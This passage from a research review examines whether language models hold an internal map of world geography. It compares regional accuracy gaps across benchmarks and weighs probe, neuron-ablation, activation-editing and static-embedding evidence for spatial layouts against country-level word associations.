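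*Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2024) tested accuracy more directly by asking ten models to name the country of each of 4,913 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19 | 53 | 37 | 21 |
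| Llama 2 (7B) | 69 | 79 | 71 | 72 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 71 | 81 | 71 | 78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 81 | 84 | 71 | 75 |

BERT did 18 percentage points worse on Africa than on Europe, Llama 2 did 2 points worse, and ChatGPT did 10 points better. These differences may not be due to model size, because the models also differ in training data, and BERT filled in a missing word while the others answered a question. Shared names also distort the comparison, because many North American cities have the same names as European ones, such as Paris, Rome and Athens, and the models tended to place them in Europe.

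Decoupes and colleagues concluded that model size doesn't guarantee good geographic knowledge. When they asked about capitals, BERT named the right country 58% of the time and the first version of Mistral 7B 51%, although Mistral has more than 60 times as many parameters.

Godey et al. also compared the models' internal vectors for cities without training a probe, which avoids the problems with the World dataset. For the 50 largest cities on each continent, they tested how well the distance between two cities' vectors predicted the real distance. The R² was 0.18 for Europe and 0.08 for Africa in Llama 3, and 0.25 and 0.07 in BERT. The fit was poor everywhere but consistently worse for Africa than for Europe, so the probe is unlikely to be the only source of regional differences.

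### Whether scale narrows the gaps in models' answers

Recent tests of models' written answers give mixed results. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested how well models reconstruct travel routes, including two pairs of models that each come from the same family. GPT-4.1-mini scored 15% in Africa and 61% in Europe, and the stronger GPT-4.1 scored 33% and 65%, so the gap narrowed from 46 to 32 points. Qwen3-30B scored 17% and 54%, and the larger Qwen3-235B scored 13% and 51%, so the gap stayed about the same.

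In tests of factual recall, even strong models have large gaps between regions. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable events in 22 countries, and they scored at least 20 points lower for 12 of those countries than for the United States. GPT-4.1 did well overall but still had significant regional gaps. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran 2026) asked 34 models for lists of facts from Wikipedia tables. Scores were lowest for Africa and Asia across model families and sizes, but 78% of the questions came from North American content, so few covered those two regions.

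Models do not always do worse on Africa. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which tests knowledge of time and place, Llama3-70B did best on questions involving African countries and much worse on cities in North America and Oceania. Models also did relatively well on Africa in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), partly because the questions included famous subjects such as Ancient Egypt. A continent's score can therefore depend as much on the questions chosen as on the models.

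*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi et al. 2026) reduced this problem by asking eight models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly on population and health statistics. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and about 50% on each of the other two countries. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 28% or 29% on Nigeria, while the other five scored between 11% and 18%, so the paper's conclusion that "scale does not help" is too strong.

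The stronger models improved even more on the United Kingdom and the United States, where they scored between 66% and 79%. That was at least 37 points higher than their scores on Nigeria, compared with a gap of roughly 20 points for the other five models. In this test, the absolute gap grew as models became more capable, which Godey and colleagues did not show for coordinates. The eight models don't belong to one suite, however, so size may not be the reason. The gap also depends on the kind of fact. When Afolabi and colleagues tested their best model on all 54 African countries, it scored 26% on statistics but 96% on culture and 98% on politics.

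## Whether accurate probes show a map or word associations

A probe can predict coordinates well for two different reasons. The language model may contain a map, meaning that it arranges places in a shared spatial layout from which the probe reads their positions. Or the model may encode only which country or region a name goes with, and the probe learns from its training data where each country is.

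### How country features can imitate latitude

Gurnee and Tegmark described this problem themselves. Suppose hidden states have a separate direction for each country, which is present only when the place is in that country. Call the direction for country *c* *f*_c, and let each direction have length 1 and stand at right angles to all the others. A probe can then use the latitude weights

$$w = \sum_c \text{lat}_c\, f_c$$

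where lat_c is the country's average latitude. With only Norway, Egypt and Argentina, *w* would be roughly 65 *f*_Norway + 27 *f*_Egypt − 35 *f*_Argentina. For any place in Egypt, the terms for Norway and Argentina contribute nothing, so the probe predicts 27. Nothing in the hidden state puts Egypt between the other two countries. The probe learned that from the coordinates in its training data.

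Barenholtz predicted each test place's coordinates from its true country alone, using the average position of that country's training places. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.911 for the probe on Llama-2-70B. A language model with no map could therefore get a higher probe score than Llama-2-70B if it encoded every place's country correctly.

### Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence for a map

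Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether probes rely on word associations by leaving one group (a country, US state or New York borough) at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe that had only memorised where each group is would have no position for the missing one. The table gives the average proximity error (0.5 is chance) with and without the group in the training data.

| Model | Countries, included / left out | US states, included / left out | New York boroughs, included / left out |
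|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.331 / 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 / 0.156 | 0.144 / 0.189 | 0.319 / 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 / 0.164 | 0.121 / 0.188 | 0.262 / 0.433 |

The error more than doubled for left-out countries but stayed far below chance. For left-out boroughs, it came close to chance. On the predicted maps, left-out countries tended to lie in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as "weak evidence" that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees.

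They also acknowledged that features for regions that cross borders could produce the same result. If Portugal is left out of the probe's training data, Portuguese places may still share Iberian or European features with places in Spain, so the probe will place them near Spain.

The error for left-out countries barely changed between the Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so this test doesn't show that larger models have a layout that generalises better. The ordinary error for countries didn't change either, although R² rose, so the proximity error may be too coarse to show an improvement.

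Gurnee and Tegmark's other evidence comes from "space neurons". They searched for neurons (single units in the model's layers) whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose weights alone predicted location fairly well, for both cities and natural landmarks. Because these neurons had learned only from predicting text, Gurnee and Tegmark called them "very strong evidence" that the model has learned spatial features and uses them.

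To see what the neurons do, they set each one to zero in turn in Llama-2-7B and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's next-word predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten of the worst-affected passages were about climate, and in seven of them the next word was a code from the Köppen climate classification. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. These neurons therefore affect the model's output, but the results fit the idea that they represent features such as "tropical" and "European" at least as well as the idea that they represent coordinates.

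A more direct test would be to set a space neuron to a range of values and check whether the predicted location changes accordingly. Gurnee and Tegmark did this only for a neuron that tracks time, and changing its value changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

Godey et al. (2024) conjecture that the underlying structure is something between a map and word associations. The model would have reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and would encode each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. Larger models would have more reference points.

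### Whether the model uses the positions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a correlation with location is not a map. His colleague Ernest Davis proposed a test based on the probe on Llama-2-70B, which puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. One could ask the model how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed one. Davis bet that the answer would not reflect the wrong position, which would suggest that the model doesn't use the map. However, the wrong position could come from the probe rather than the model.

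In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) specifies more precisely how a model must use its internal structure for that structure to represent the world. Later processing must respond to the structure, and the model's success must depend on how closely the structure fits the world. A match alone is not enough, since internal states may match the world's layout only because language statistics match it too.

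In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) looked for such effects by editing hidden states in GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They trained a coordinate probe, then changed each city's hidden state in small steps along the probe's gradient, the direction that changes the probe's error fastest. A separate classifier predicted the city's country from the last layer.

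In GPT-Neo, edits that brought the probe's prediction closer to the true coordinates made the country classifier more accurate. Edits in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference. Moving Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not enough to change the predicted country.

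Chen and colleagues also had GPT-Neo complete sentences saying which country a city is in. Edits towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from them cut it to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. But repeated edits away from the truth can push a hidden state far outside its normal range, which could ruin any prediction. They compared the edits with random noise only in the classifier experiment, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about geography in particular.

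The experiments show that later processing responds to the direction the probe found, but word associations would produce the same changes, so the results don't establish that the model computes with positions. In the formula above, the latitude direction is a sum of country features, with positive weights for northern countries and negative weights for southern ones. Pushing Tokyo's hidden state south along that direction therefore weakens the feature for Japan and strengthens the one for Argentina. A more informative experiment would edit the hidden state to move a city within its country and test whether the model's answers about distances change.

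*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a stronger test in a much simpler setting, using a GPT-2 model trained only on random walks through Manhattan's streets. The researchers inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the model a legal move, and checked which intersection's feature grew most. This recovered the street map from how the model processes moves. The features clustered more by which moves were legal at each intersection than by closeness on the map. A model can therefore have a usable map whose internal layout only loosely resembles the real one.

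Similar work on ordinary language models is at an early stage. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B sentences that place each of 249 British towns a stated distance from a city, such as "two hundred miles". They then replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a sentence saying "near". The replacements had the largest effects in the early layers, at the end of the number, so the effects may reflect how the model processes numbers more than how it processes space. The team calls the results preliminary.

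### Static vectors on the same places

If word associations are enough for a probe to work, it should also work on static word embeddings, which contain little else. Liétard and colleagues found Word2Vec about as good as the neural models of 2021. Barenholtz repeated the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's World dataset, using the same kind of probe and the same split into training and test places.

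Three widely used sets of word vectors, averaged over the words in each name, gave an R² of 0.50 (GloVe), 0.56 (Word2Vec) and 0.59 (fastText). These averages can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares these sets of vectors on the 5,984 test places that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector. The within-country correlation measures how well a probe orders places inside their own country, after subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values.

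| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
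| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² without any processing of context, but their typical error is twice as large. Pythia-2.8B must therefore place most names more precisely while making some very large mistakes, which count heavily in R².

Llama-2-7B outperforms every static vector on all three measures, and it still outperforms word vectors when its probe has only 300 inputs. Averaging the model's own input vectors over all the tokens in a name gave only 0.53 and 0.60 on a slightly larger set of places, so most of its advantage comes from processing the name in context.

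Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in each part of the world. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to American universities such as Purdue. Southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". A probe can combine many such associations to predict coordinates, even though no single word specifies them.

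Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Each article vector belongs to a known place, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the World dataset. They therefore show that associations can be enough to reach this accuracy, but not that a language model reaches it the same way. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, so a larger one might do more than sort places by country.

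### How much of the score is knowing the country

Every probe in the table orders places poorly within countries. Replacing each of the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences the probe predicts between places in the same country therefore lower its overall score.

But the hidden states contain more local detail than these correlations suggest. Barenholtz removed everything a linear model could predict from a place's country and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's R² was about zero because nearly all the variance is between countries, but its within-country correlations for Llama-2-7B were 0.55 and 0.53, up from 0.35 and 0.23. For Pythia-2.8B, they were 0.47 and 0.49. The ordinary probe misses much of this detail because predicting the right country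 reduces its error far more.

Removing the additional information shared with GloVe lowered Llama-2-7B's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so simple word averages don't account for most of the local ordering. This result is some of the best evidence for a finer layout, though associations with states or provinces could also produce that ordering.

Barenholtz also left out whole continents, a harder test than leaving out single countries. Every probe then did worse than guessing the mean. R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. A probe trained without Portugal can still use Spain to estimate where it is, but not when all of Europe is left out. Gurnee and Tegmark's better results for countries may therefore come from interpolating between places the probe was trained on.

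The probe's failure on the Americas doesn't rule out a map. Without the Americas, the probe is trained on almost no longitudes in the western half of the range and has to extrapolate. If the model's map is curved, a linear probe fitted to one part of it can fail badly on another.

### How word statistics can form a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such a curved layout could arise from word associations. They assume that how often two place names appear together, relative to how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places:

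$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Here *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the frequencies of the two names, *P*ᵢⱼ is how often they occur near each other, and *C* is some function of distance. Static word embeddings compress a table of these co-occurrences into a few numbers per word. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced places on a map that wraps around at its edges, each of these numbers varies across the map as a wave. One number might rise and fall once across the map, and another twice. If co-occurrence fades smoothly with distance, the longest waves are the strongest.

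A linear probe can rebuild a coordinate by adding waves together. For a coordinate *x* that runs from −1 to 1, the sum is

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first two give 0.76, and the first ten give 0.94. A few slow waves are therefore enough to produce a recognisable but blurry map.

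Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls roughly as *r*^(−1/*D*), where *r* is the number of components the probe can use and *D* is the number of dimensions. In one dimension, doubling *r* halves the squared error. A map has two dimensions, so halving the error takes four times as many components. This is because waves on a map can run in many directions, so doubling the maximum frequency quadruples the number of waves to cover.

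The geographic evidence covers only the 48 contiguous US states. Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted waves with the main patterns in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, and found good agreement by eye. They tested the predicted fall in error on the years 1900 to 2020, not on places. The theory also doesn't predict how R² should rise from Pythia-14M to Pythia-2.8B, because *r* is the number of components given to the probe, not the size of the model.

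The theory also makes the map and word-association readings less distinct. Word associations can produce a shared spatial layout, so finding such a layout doesn't show that the model has learned more than word associations.

### What this means for Godey and colleagues' result

Godey and colleagues split the places at random and didn't hold out whole countries or continents, so their scores can't show whether the probes found a map or word associations. Pythia-14M and Pythia-160M did no better than the best static word vectors on the same list of places. A rough map in a tiny model may therefore require little more than word statistics.

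Larger models may score higher largely because their predictions sort places by country better. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude lies within countries, so most of the gain from Pythia-14M to Pythia-2.8B must come from predictions landing closer to the right country. This could happen because the model has a sharper map or because it has stronger associations with the country's name.

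This is an inference from Barenholtz's results, because the within-country test covered only Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. Decoupes and Guille's results for French towns suggest that finer detail may also improve with size. Running the within-country test on every Pythia model, before and after removing country information, would show how much of the gain from size is local detail.
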